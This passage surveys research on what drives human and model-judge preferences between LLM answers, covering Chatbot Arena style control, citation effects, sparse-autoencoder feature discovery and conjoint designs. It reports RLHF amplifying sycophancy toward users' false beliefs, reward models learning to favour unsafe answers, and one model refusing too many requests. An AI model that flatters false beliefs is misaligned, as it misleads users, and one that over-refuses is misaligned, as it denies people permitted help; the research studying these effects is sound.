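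Five crowdworkers without internet access also judged each pairing of an explained correction with an agreeing reply. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the misconception, so the agreeing reply did not flatter any belief of their own, and their mistakes are better evidence that falsehoods are hard to spot than that raters like agreement. The regression and the misconception test therefore support each other less than they seem to, because the regression shows that raters like replies that agree with them, while the test shows that persuasive falsehoods fool people.

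Researchers later fitted separate Bayesian regressions for different kinds of task and also found that people preferred responses supporting their own stance. The users disliked it when a model admitted its limits and were not very sensitive to errors. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* similarly found a "concerning bias" in how evaluators rated factual mistakes in deliberately flawed answers. But raters are not always indifferent to mistakes, as the work on citations below shows.

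Training can magnify the effect of a weight as small as 0.24. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard idealisation of RLHF, in which training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *r* is the response's reward, and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose that before RLHF a model agrees with a false belief half the time, and that agreement adds 0.24 to the reward, with no other difference between the responses. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.24β), so the model agrees 56% of the time at β = 1 and 92% of the time at β = 10.

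In practice, a response that agrees with a false belief also loses some reward for truthfulness, and the net difference in reward determines whether training moves the model toward or away from agreement. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoured agreement on a substantial share of prompts. When Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 2 preference model to pick the best of several responses, two forms of sycophancy fell, though less than they did with a version of the model prompted to value truth. Some forms rose during Anthropic's reinforcement learning, however.

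### Length and formatting in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes, with one strength per model. In August 2024, its operators asked whether some models were winning on presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their answer, called style control, which adds four terms to the usual equation:

P(A preferred) = σ(s_A − s_B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)

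The two *s* terms are the models' strengths. Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one style attribute, which is either length in tokens or the number of lists, headers or bold passages. This difference is divided by the two answers' total, as in the length example above, and then normalised. Each *g* is a weight, fitted at the same time as the strengths.

| Attributes included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
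|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If "normalised" means divided by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of otherwise even comparisons. A weight can depend heavily on which other attributes are in the regression. For example, the weight on lists more than triples when the analyst leaves out length, because answers with lists tend to be long. But the weight on length hardly changes when the analyst leaves out formatting.

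The effect on the rankings was considerable for some models and nil for others:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS wrote in its summary that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed sixth overall. On a subset of hard prompts, it moved from fourth to third, while GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Small weights can still reorder a leaderboard when its models are closely matched and differ a lot in style.

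Suppose one model beats another 60% of the time and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. A 60% win rate is a log-odds of 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, or a corrected win rate of 54%.

This subtraction assumes that voters respond to a model's usual length as they do to occasional changes in length. Because each model's strength absorbs its usual length, the length weight is estimated from occasions when a model's answer is longer than usual compared with its opponent's. Style control then applies that weight to the usual differences in length between models. If voters enjoy an occasional long answer but tire of a model that always writes at length, the correction will be too large.

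LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method by adding the number of emojis and the answer's sentiment, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The site, now called Arena, announced plans to bring sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard. It still publishes the original method, under the names of Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang. The approach has also been used on other datasets, including one in which the style attribute of most interest was the number of citations.

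### How researchers and model judges weigh citations

Citations involve both substance and style, because they let readers check claims but also make an answer look well researched to readers who check nothing. Hou and colleagues studied both people and model judges. Their main dataset, SciArena, contains researchers' preferences between AI-written answers to questions about the scientific literature. They kept 12,249 comparisons in which the researchers had a clear favourite and both answers contained at least one citation. The answers came from 23 models, and the two models in each pair worked from the same retrieved documents.

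The team separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity by Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. Entropy is high when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources.

| Answer | Citations | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Four sources, once each | 4 | 2.0 |
| One source three times, another once | 4 | 0.8 |
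| Four sources, twice each | 8 | 2.0 |

The first and third answers are equally diverse, but the third cites everything twice. In this regression, the weight on citation count measures how much raters value extra citations that add no diversity.

Hou and colleagues also included the age of the cited work, the length of the answer and the share of its content that the other answer lacked, which they estimated using semantic similarity. They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression whose slopes and intercepts can vary between groups, such as the AI models that wrote the answers. The table gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each attribute. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are general-purpose language models, while Skywork was trained specifically to judge responses. An asterisk marks effects that are not statistically distinguishable from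 zero.

| Attribute | Researchers | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Citation count | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |
| Older citations | +0.7* | −0.4* | −0.4* | −0.5* | −0.6* |
| Length | −1.2* | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0* |
| Unique content | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

Researchers preferred a wider spread of sources (95% interval 0.1 to 3.5 points) and fewer citations overall (−5.3 to −1.8 points). The second effect is firmer than the first, which is barely established because its interval starts just above zero. To check the whole model, the team ranked the 23 AI models by their fitted starting points and got nearly the same order as SciArena's own leaderboard (rank correlation 0.92).

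The table's effect for citation diversity is three or four times as large for model judges as for researchers, but this may reflect more consistent choices rather than greater concern for diversity. Ratios between effects are therefore a fairer comparison. Researchers' effect for diversity is 0.42 times their effect for unique content. The ratio is 0.38 for Gemma and 0.34 for Qwen, so these two judges seem to weigh diversity against content much as the researchers do. Llama (0.66) and Skywork (0.77) put more emphasis on diversity, although the researchers' ratio is too uncertain to support strong conclusions about the gap.

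Differences in consistency can't explain the results for length. Three of the judges clearly favoured longer answers, while the researchers showed no such preference. When Hou and colleagues told the judges not to let length influence them, at least 97% of the judges' decisions stayed the same. Skywork's choices showed no preference on length but by far the strongest bias against extra citations. Anyone who replaces human raters with a model judge is also choosing which of these patterns to train on.

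The second dataset, ResearchQA, had only 169 usable comparisons, judged by 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise. The citation effects had the same signs as in the first dataset but were larger, at +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for count. Annotators also penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation, while none of the four judges showed a clear effect. This is the exception to the finding that people overlook errors. These annotators had access to the cited sources, and a missing reference is easy to spot.

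ResearchQA is a weak replication, though. The interval for citation count runs from −12.9 to −0.05, so it only just excludes zero. More seriously, every comparison involved the same two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the regression had no term for which model wrote each answer. If one model wrote better answers and also cited more varied sources, the regression would attribute the difference in quality to diversity. Length could be confounded in the same way, since its effect was 21.4 points in this dataset but slightly negative in SciArena.

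Hou and colleagues tested whether the judges respond to citations themselves by altering only the reference lists in ResearchQA answers. They changed publication years to future years or to random wrong past ones, scrambled the words in titles, or swapped web addresses between references. The first three changes lowered the judges' preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping addresses lowered it by 2 to 4 points, and the effect was clear only for Gemma and Skywork.

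The judges react to reference lists but don't seem to check them much. All four marked an answer down more for wrong past years than for future ones, even though a future year is obviously an error and they could not look up the true dates. No people took part in this test, so the evidence on citations for human raters is still correlational.

### Why Search Arena points the other way

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported nearly the reverse in *Search Arena*. They added a section to Chatbot Arena for models that search the web, and between March and May 2025 collected about 12,000 votes from people who had typed their own questions. Using the style-control method, they found a weight of 0.209 on the number of citations. In an otherwise even contest, a one-standard-deviation increase in citations raised a response's chance of winning by about five percentage points, whereas SciArena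 found a loss of 3.5.

| | Search Arena | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Website visitors | 102 researchers | 31 PhD-level annotators |
| More citations | +5 | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Longer answer | +8 | −1.2* | +21.4 |

The Search Arena figures are converted from its published weights and assume an even contest. A standard deviation is also a different number of words or citations in each dataset, but the signs can still be compared.

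The disagreement may come partly from the regressions' different controls. Hou and colleagues held diversity fixed, so extra citations were repeats. In Search Arena, an answer with more citations would often have had more sources too, which people may like. The variance inflation factors in Hou and colleagues' regressions were all below 2, so the correlation between citation count and diversity cannot exceed about 0.71. In SciArena, where diversity had an effect of 1.8 points, leaving it out would add at most 0.71 × 1.8, or 1.3 points, to the effect of citation count. That would still leave a loss of about 2.3 points. In ResearchQA, where diversity had a much larger effect, the loss of 6.5 points could become a small gain. The control for diversity therefore explains part of the disagreement but can't reverse the main result.

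How each team selected and measured citations may also matter. Hou and colleagues excluded any pair in which an answer had no citations, so their weights don't measure the effect of having some citations rather than none. Style control measures differences in proportion to the total, so going from two citations to four counts as a much bigger change than going from twenty to twenty-two. If people want a few citations but find dozens irritating, a proportional measure would reflect more of the desire for a few, and an absolute measure more of the irritation at dozens. Neither team tested whether preferences reverse as citations increase.

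The tasks also differed, which seems especially important. In SciArena, both models worked from the same documents, so more citations did not indicate more research. In Search Arena, each system searched for itself, and those that searched more cited more. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its contests when its search context (the amount of web material it could draw on) was large and 57.6% when it was medium, although a similar comparison for GPT-4o showed no clear difference. Voters who preferred answers with more citations may have been responding to the better information that came with them.

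The remaining possible explanation is that the raters differed. Scientists may be harder to impress with references than the general public, and both groups of experts did dislike extra citations. But the two expert groups had very different weights on length, so expertise doesn't determine how someone responds to presentation. Experts and visitors both had access to sources, because Search Arena's citations were clickable, but they may well have used that access differently. Unless experts and ordinary visitors judge the same answers, we can't separate the effects of the raters from those of the tasks.

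Miroyan and colleagues' best-known finding is that irrelevant citations helped an answer about as much as supporting ones. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to split each answer into claims and check whether the cited page supported each claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting citations had no significant effect. They concluded that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations and may be responding to their mere presence.

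The data fit that conclusion but don't establish it. An answer with more cited claims of any kind is likely to be longer, and length had a weight of 0.334 in the full dataset. If the automatic checker sometimes confused supporting with irrelevant citations, its errors would also have made the two weights more similar. And for some of the "irrelevant" citations, the model had inferred only slightly more than its source supported, so a voter would have had to read the source closely to object.

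Visitors to a search site favoured answers with more citations, though some of that preference may have been for fuller research. Experts on scientific questions did not favour extra citations to the same sources, and in the larger dataset they marked answers down for them. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that people like or dislike citations. Adding source diversity to the regression on Search Arena's public votes would help test whether visitors were partly responding to fuller research, and it would require no new data.

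### When a style weight stands for quality

An objection to all of these regressions is that style may be a proxy for quality. LMSYS raises it with the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which is longer and may also be better. If it is better, the weight on length includes some credit for the explanation, and style control removes that credit from the scores of models that give such explanations.

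There is some evidence that the weight on length partly reflects a liking for useful detail. In Search Arena, the weight on length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for requests to look up a single fact. A liking for long text itself should not depend much on the question, whereas a liking for useful detail should matter less for these requests, because there is little useful detail to add after, for example, naming the inventor of the lambda calculus. Similarly, researchers in SciArena had no clear preference for length in a regression that included a measure of each answer's unique content.

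Refusals cause a similar problem. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined contests between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noticed two differences. GPT-4o mini wrote in a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused too many requests. A refusal is usually short and contains no lists, so when one loses to a real answer, the regression can attribute the win to length and formatting when the actual cause was answering the question. LMSYS notes that the method could include words associated with refusal, but its published version did not.

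The bias can also run the other way. If models pad their responses when they can't answer the question, long answers will tend to be worse than they look on other measures, and the weight on length will understate how much voters like length for its own sake. Which effect is larger probably depends on the models being compared.

The weights are still useful for describing which attributes win votes, and a reward model trained on those votes can learn to favour length whether or not voters cared about it. Hou and colleagues make the same point about model judges, which can come to rely on features that never caused anyone's preference. The objection matters when someone uses a weight to remove a bias. In the earlier example of a model that wins 60% of the time with longer answers, full style control cut its win rate to 54%. If half of the length weight really reflected better content, the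 correct win rate would be 57%, and the leaderboard would be penalising the model for being thorough.

A style-controlled ranking is therefore best read alongside the raw one. If a model ranks well on both, presentation probably contributes little to its rank. A model that drops twelve places, as Grok-2 mini did, may have been winning on style or giving fuller answers, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which. To find out, LMSYS proposed randomised trials that vary length and formatting directly.

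## Discovering the attributes from the data

LMSYS left refusals out of style control but knew they might matter. Researchers would be much less likely to think of adding a term for mentioning environmental sustainability. Without listing that attribute in advance, Movva and colleagues found that it lowers a response's win rate by 34 percentage points in a dataset called Community Alignment. They also found a 31-point penalty for refusals in votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

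A regression can only estimate weights for the attributes it includes. Discovery methods propose attributes from the data and then test whether each one predicts raters' choices. The test is essential because a language model can easily propose any number of attributes that sound sensible.

### From two embeddings to a named feature

Movva and colleagues first use a model to turn each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting response B's embedding from response A's describes how the two differ, but a reader can't interpret any single number in the result.

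A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, rewrites this difference as a sum of a few reusable parts:

e_A − e_B ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

Here e_A and e_B are the two embeddings. Each *v* is a feature's direction, which is the same for every pair, and each *z* is that feature's strength in this pair. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum reproduces the differences as closely as possible with only about four of the 32 strengths per pair nonzero. This limit makes the autoencoder sparse and pushes each feature to represent one difference that recurs across many pairs.

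*z* is positive when A has more of the feature and negative when B does. On the Moon pair, *z* would probably be positive for a detailed-explanation feature, and it would be zero for an emoji feature. A's false claim about sunlight might not affect *z* at all, since one wrong sentence barely changes what a text is about or how it sounds.

The next step is to name the features. GPT-5 reads five pairs on which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description of how the responses differ. It does this five times with different pairs. To check each description's accuracy, GPT-5 mini reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better, and the team correlates these marks with the feature's actual values. They keep the best of the five descriptions and discard the feature if that description's correlation is not statistically significant. Between 16 and 31 of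 the 32 features passed this test in each of the seven datasets.

A description can pass the significance test even if it correlates only weakly with its feature. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, which would account for only 3% of the feature's variation. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise reading the underlying pairs.

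The method uses the raters' labels only in the last step, the logistic regression. The regression tests one feature at a time and controls only for length, so the effects can overlap. In LMArena, for example, cautious and noncommittal framing carries a 21-point penalty, but some of that probably reflects the refusal penalty, so the two shouldn't be added together.

The team also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, so their results provide little evidence about how raters weigh accuracy against other attributes.

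### Measurable and expressed preferences

The autoencoder and the descriptions need no labels. They show a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the attributes on which its paired responses differ. The dataset's expressed preferences are the features that predict which response raters chose.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but their responses vary in different ways. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, and they differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt under instructions to express diverse values. Those responses differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A developer can check how responses vary before paying for any labels, and can collect different ones if they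 don't vary in the right ways.

The sustainability penalty shows how much an expressed preference can depend on which responses raters are shown. Raters apparently disliked sustainability advice because it often didn't fit the question. For example, one response to a question about building a website recommended a host powered by renewable energy, and another suggested thrift shopping to a user who wanted a formal outfit. The instruction to produce diverse values had led to many such responses. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of Community Alignment's raters place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

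Movva and colleagues use the AUC, or area under the curve, to measure how much of raters' behaviour the features explain. Given one random pair that A won and one that B won, the AUC is the chance that the model assigns A a higher probability of winning in the first pair than in the second. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Averaged over five datasets, the sparse features scored 0.672 and a fine-tuned reward model 0.766. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts carried much of the signal that the embeddings could predict.

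The results varied widely around the average. In LMArena, the features scored 0.700 against the reward model's 0.716, so they missed very little. In Anthropic's hh-rlhf data, they scored 0.587 against the reward model's 0.789.

Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. When a model judged the explanations, 60.4% matched at least one feature active in the pair of responses being compared, versus 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The judge's instructions were to ignore direction, so a rater who praised a discussion of AI would match a feature described as avoiding AI. The result therefore supports the claim that the features pick out relevant topics, but it doesn't confirm the sign of any weight.

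### Opposite weights on refusals

The datasets differ most strikingly on refusals. The table gives effects on win rate, in percentage points, from comparing pairs that lean opposite ways on the feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 |
| hh-rlhf | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
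| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 |

A 31-point effect means that a refusal wins about 35% of the time in an otherwise even LMArena contest. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values on this feature and found that the refusals were mostly appropriate. They also found that the other response often contained unsafe material, and that visitors overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response.

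LMArena's visitors do not necessarily care less about safety than Anthropic's crowdworkers. The visitors wrote their own prompts, and someone who asks for an erotic story presumably wants one. The crowdworkers were told to pick the more harmful response, which the dataset records as the rejected one, so the harmlessness labels partly measure how well they followed that instruction.

The features also differ between datasets, because each dataset has its own autoencoder. LMArena's refusal feature is active in 16% of pairs, but a model judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. At least 45% of the pairs where the feature is active therefore contain no explicit refusal, so the feature must also respond to something milder, such as evasiveness.

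To compare datasets on common terms, the team had GPT-5 mini annotate 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for 12 general features. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in hh-rlhf. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that a small set of preferences generalises across topics. Both findings could hold, because the same short list of attributes could describe every dataset while their weights change sign between datasets.

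Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, made a cleaner comparison by having three model judges label pairs that people had already judged. The effect of a feature for fulfilling inappropriate or harmful requests was about six points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 than for people. Because the responses and the feature are the same for everyone, this gap has to come from the judges, although the people and the models may have had different instructions.

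Training one reward model on both LMArena and hh-rlhf gives it conflicting evidence about refusals. How it scores refusals will depend on how many pairs come from each dataset and whether it can distinguish the two datasets' prompts.

### Changing the labels and fitting personal weights

Movva and colleagues tested whether the refusal feature could locate the labels responsible for unsafe behaviour. They flipped the labels on the LMArena pairs where the feature was strongest, so that the refusal counted as preferred, and trained reward models on the original and altered data. Flipping 1,000 labels raised accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original labels had learned to favour unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other sections stayed within the margin of error.

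The same flips rearranged LMArena's leaderboard. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points. The new ranking may be a better guide to which models are safe and useful, but it no longer measures what visitors liked, because the developers' judgement has replaced some of the visitors' votes.

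The experiment shows that these labels affect what a reward model learns, but not why the visitors voted as they did. Movva and colleagues write that they cannot be sure their features causally affect human preferences.

Discovered features can also show where raters differ. When the team fitted random slopes to the Community Alignment data, the most divisive feature was prose as opposed to lists. Its weight had a standard deviation of 0.42 between raters, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. The average weight on prose was −0.37, and an estimated 18% of raters preferred prose.

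The team then gave each rater a personal weight on this one feature and kept the shared weights for all the others. With 16 conversations per rater, the AUC on that rater's remaining choices improved by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it comes from a single weight, and a developer can see exactly what is being personalised. Adapting the format to each user is fairly harmless, but adapting the political slant could mean people see only what they already believe.

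### Compressing labels into written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, a model judges responses according to a list of written principles, called a constitution. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start instead from a set of preference labels and look for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those labels as possible.

Their algorithm prompts a language model with one labelled pair at a time to propose principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the labelled pairs, judging which response the principle favours or whether it isn't relevant. The algorithm discards principles that apply to less than 10% of pairs or get more labels wrong than right, and ranks the rest by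 the number of labels they get right minus the number they get wrong.

Discovering attributes this way requires very little data. In one experiment, 65 labelled pairs were enough to produce a useful constitution. But the method doesn't assign weights to the principles. Findeis and colleagues found that favouring the overly lengthy response matched raters' preferences on 57% of LMArena pairs. That figure includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany length, and it doesn't measure how raters choose when the longer response is also the vaguer one.

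Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, show how much this omission matters. They gave the same principles to a language model, which could combine them in any way, and to a simple majority vote, in which each relevant principle counted once. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. Since the principles were identical, the disagreement came from how each method resolved conflicts between them. The constitution lists both correctness and brevity as good, but how much of one to give up for the other depends on the model that applies it, and these tradeoffs are the weights that the analyst wanted to find.

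One remedy is to treat the principles as attributes and run a regression on them. Movva and colleagues did this on five datasets to compare the two methods, using the ten leading attributes from each method per dataset. When they fitted each method's attributes separately, 43 of the 50 sparse features and 28 of the 50 principles had statistically significant weights. With both sets in the same regression, the counts were 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI had more significant attributes on PKU-SafeRLHF, by eight to four in the joint regression. On LMArena, none of its principles mentioned unsafe content or Markdown formatting, although formatting was worth 19 points. Movva and colleagues invented one of the two methods, but the joint regression suggests that each finds some attributes the other misses.

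### Plausible reasons that the rater never had

Suppose a language model is given the label showing that a rater chose response A on the Moon pair, and is prompted to explain the choice. It might generate the reason that the rater preferred a full explanation. If the label had been B, it could just as easily have generated the reason that the rater preferred a concise and accurate answer. Both reasons are plausible, but neither is evidence about the rater, because the model generated a reason to fit the label it was given. Using that label to support the reason would be circular.

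Testing the proposed principle on other pairs exposes some invented reasons, because a reason that doesn't fit the rater's other choices will predict them badly. Findeis and colleagues found that performance fell on every dataset when they skipped the testing and filtering. But a principle can pass the test merely because it correlates with what the rater responded to.

An experiment by Findeis and colleagues illustrates both points. They took pairs from AlpacaEval, a dataset of human judgements, and flipped every label. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the flipped labels when given no principles, and with 66% on pairs it hadn't seen when given principles drawn from 65 flipped pairs. Reassuringly, the method followed the labels even when they contradicted the model's default preferences. But the constitutions described preferences that the researchers had created by reversing the data, which shows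 that a readable list of principles can predict labels even if no rater holds those principles.

On the original labels, GPT-4o reproduced the raters' choices about as well without a constitution as with one. The model already shared most of the raters' preferences, so its success couldn't show that the principles explained their choices. Reconstruction is therefore least informative in the ordinary case, where people and models broadly agree. Findeis and colleagues add that several different constitutions may fit the same data equally well, and their software displays a warning against reading the principles as a rater's actual reasoning.

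The circularity is worse when nobody tests the guesses. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to infer which features had led annotators to each label. It had to pick one of five options under each of five headings (style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness). A choice between two soup recipes would therefore receive a reason under harmlessness even if harm had played no part in it. They applied this method to UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model, so there were no human motives to recover. The inferred features did help with the paper's goal of stopping a model from drifting towards a narrow style during repeated training, but that success doesn't make them evidence about raters.

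In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), model judges compare items in pairs and explain their choices, and a statistical model combines the explanations into a list of features. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has a model write reasons for choices in a given domain, condenses them into a few dimensions and scores every option on each. Model-written reasons can suggest attributes in this way, but the analyst still needs real choices to find out whether people give those attributes any weight.

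Another safeguard is to hide the preference labels from the model that proposes attributes. In the sparse autoencoder method, GPT-5 describes how responses differ without knowing which one won, so it can't invent a reason for the choice, though it can still misdescribe a feature. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) nearly does the same. GPT-4o proposes features by comparing texts with one another, and the method keeps those that best help another language model predict the wording of the texts. GPT-4 then rates responses on each feature, and a regression estimates the weights. The labels aren't completely hidden, because the team drew the features only from preferred responses, so the method would miss any fault that appears only in rejected ones.

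### What discovery adds and what it depends on

Discovery hasn't made expert lists obsolete as predictors. Bravansky and colleagues compared their features with 14 chosen by experts:

| Features | Accuracy on hh-rlhf | Accuracy on Reddit preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 14 chosen by experts | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 67.9% |

With the same number of features, the expert list did better than the discovered attributes on one dataset and almost exactly as well on the other. Discovery adds attributes specific to a dataset, such as the sustainability penalty, which general lists of qualities like "truthful" and "helpful" omit.

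The attributes it finds depend heavily on the embedding. In hh-rlhf, a regression on the full embeddings had an AUC of 0.647, well below the reward model's 0.789, so most of the shortfall was there before the autoencoder reduced the embeddings to 32 features. Attributes that a language model rates directly seem to predict these choices better, judging by the expert list's 68.9% and Sharma and colleagues' 71.3%. The comparison is loose because the studies used different subsets and measures, but it suggests that the embedding misses things that raters respond to and that a model can detect when asked.

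More readable features can also be worse at predicting choices. Wedgwood and colleagues compared several ways of extracting 32 features. The sparse autoencoder gave 18 that a model could describe reliably, whereas principal component analysis, an older technique that finds the directions of greatest variation, gave four. Both predicted the model judges' choices with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.67. Features taken from a neural network trained on those choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of the 32 had a reliable description. A short list of nameable attributes with fixed weights therefore leaves out much of what influenced these judges.

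The model that writes or applies the descriptions matters too. When Clifford and colleagues had different language models apply the same principle to the same pair, the models agreed on which response it favoured 73% of the time. The same model run again agreed with itself 81% of the time, so some of the disagreement is ordinary inconsistency and the rest reflects different interpretations of the wording. In the sparse autoencoder method, GPT-5 writes the descriptions and GPT-5 mini checks them. Two models from one company may share an interpretation that people wouldn't, although three outside researchers found all 47 of the descriptions they reviewed clear.

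The features also depend on which models wrote the responses. As newer models stop making some mistakes and start making others, the measurable preferences change, and an autoencoder trained on new pairs will learn different features. A fixed list has the advantage that the same attributes can be measured in every dataset. Movva and colleagues combined the two approaches by using discovery to choose 12 features and then comparing those same features across five datasets.

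## Controlled changes to responses

An attribute's weight shows only a correlation with raters' choices, whether an expert listed the attribute or a sparse autoencoder found it. To test whether the attribute influences those choices, researchers can change the responses themselves. For example, they can make an answer longer without changing its information. If raters prefer one version, the preference must come from the length or from something else that changed with it.

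In an experiment, a random draw decides whether a rater sees the long or short version of a response. Length can then correlate only by chance with the topic, the rater's patience or any other attribute that the change didn't affect, including those nobody measured.

Researchers produce the versions in three main ways. They can prompt a model to answer confidently or cautiously, for example, and hide that instruction from the raters. This takes little effort, but the model writes a fresh answer each time, so the facts may change along with the tone. They can also have a model rewrite a finished response to change one trait, which keeps the two versions more alike. Finally, they can run a factorial experiment, which varies several attributes at once and includes every combination. When there are too many combinations to show, researchers draw each attribute's value at random, as conjoint experiments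 usually do.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose researchers write four answers to each of many questions, covering every combination of accurate or inaccurate and assertive or hedged. Raters see versions picked at random and score them from 1 to 5. These average ratings are invented:

| | Assertive | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Inaccurate | 3.8 | 3.0 |

Accuracy adds 0.4 points to an assertive answer (4.2 − 3.8) and 0.6 to a hedged one (3.6 − 3.0), an average of 0.5. Assertiveness adds 0.6 points to an accurate answer (4.2 − 3.6) and 0.8 to an inaccurate one (3.8 − 3.0), an average of 0.7. Assertiveness therefore affects these raters' scores more than accuracy does, and they rate an assertive, inaccurate answer (3.8) above a hedged, accurate one (3.6).

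The interaction is the difference between the two accuracy effects, 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. An error costs 0.6 points in a hedged answer but only 0.4 in an assertive one. As a regression, with A and S equal to 1 for accurate and assertive answers and 0 otherwise, the table becomes

rating = 3.0 + 0.6A + 0.8S − 0.2AS.

The coefficient of 0.6 on A is the effect of accuracy in hedged answers, though readers of published regressions can easily mistake such a coefficient for the average effect. A negative interaction can also come from the rating scale, because raters who already give an assertive answer 5 out of 5 can't rate it higher for being accurate.

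The averages of 0.5 and 0.7 give all four kinds of answer equal weight, but real answers don't come in equal numbers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Its other figures imply that about 17% of answers were hedged. Weighted by the shares of unhedged and hedged answers, the average effect of accuracy in the invented example is 0.83 × 0.4 + 0.17 × 0.6 = 0.43.

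An analyst who simply compared accurate with inaccurate answers in such data would overstate the effect of accuracy by 0.10. The average accurate answer would score 0.889 × 4.2 + 0.111 × 3.6 = 4.13 and the average inaccurate one 0.753 × 3.8 + 0.247 × 3.0 = 3.60, a difference of 0.53. Models hedge more when they are wrong, so this difference includes part of the penalty for hedging.

### Randomising many attributes at once

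Marketing researchers introduced conjoint analysis in the early 1970s to learn which features of a product people wanted. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, worked out which causal effects the method can measure. In one of their experiments, 311 people chose between invented presidential candidates who differed on eight attributes, including religion, income and military service. The attributes could be combined into 186,624 possible candidates, but participants compared only 1,733 pairs, so fewer than 2% of those candidates appeared.

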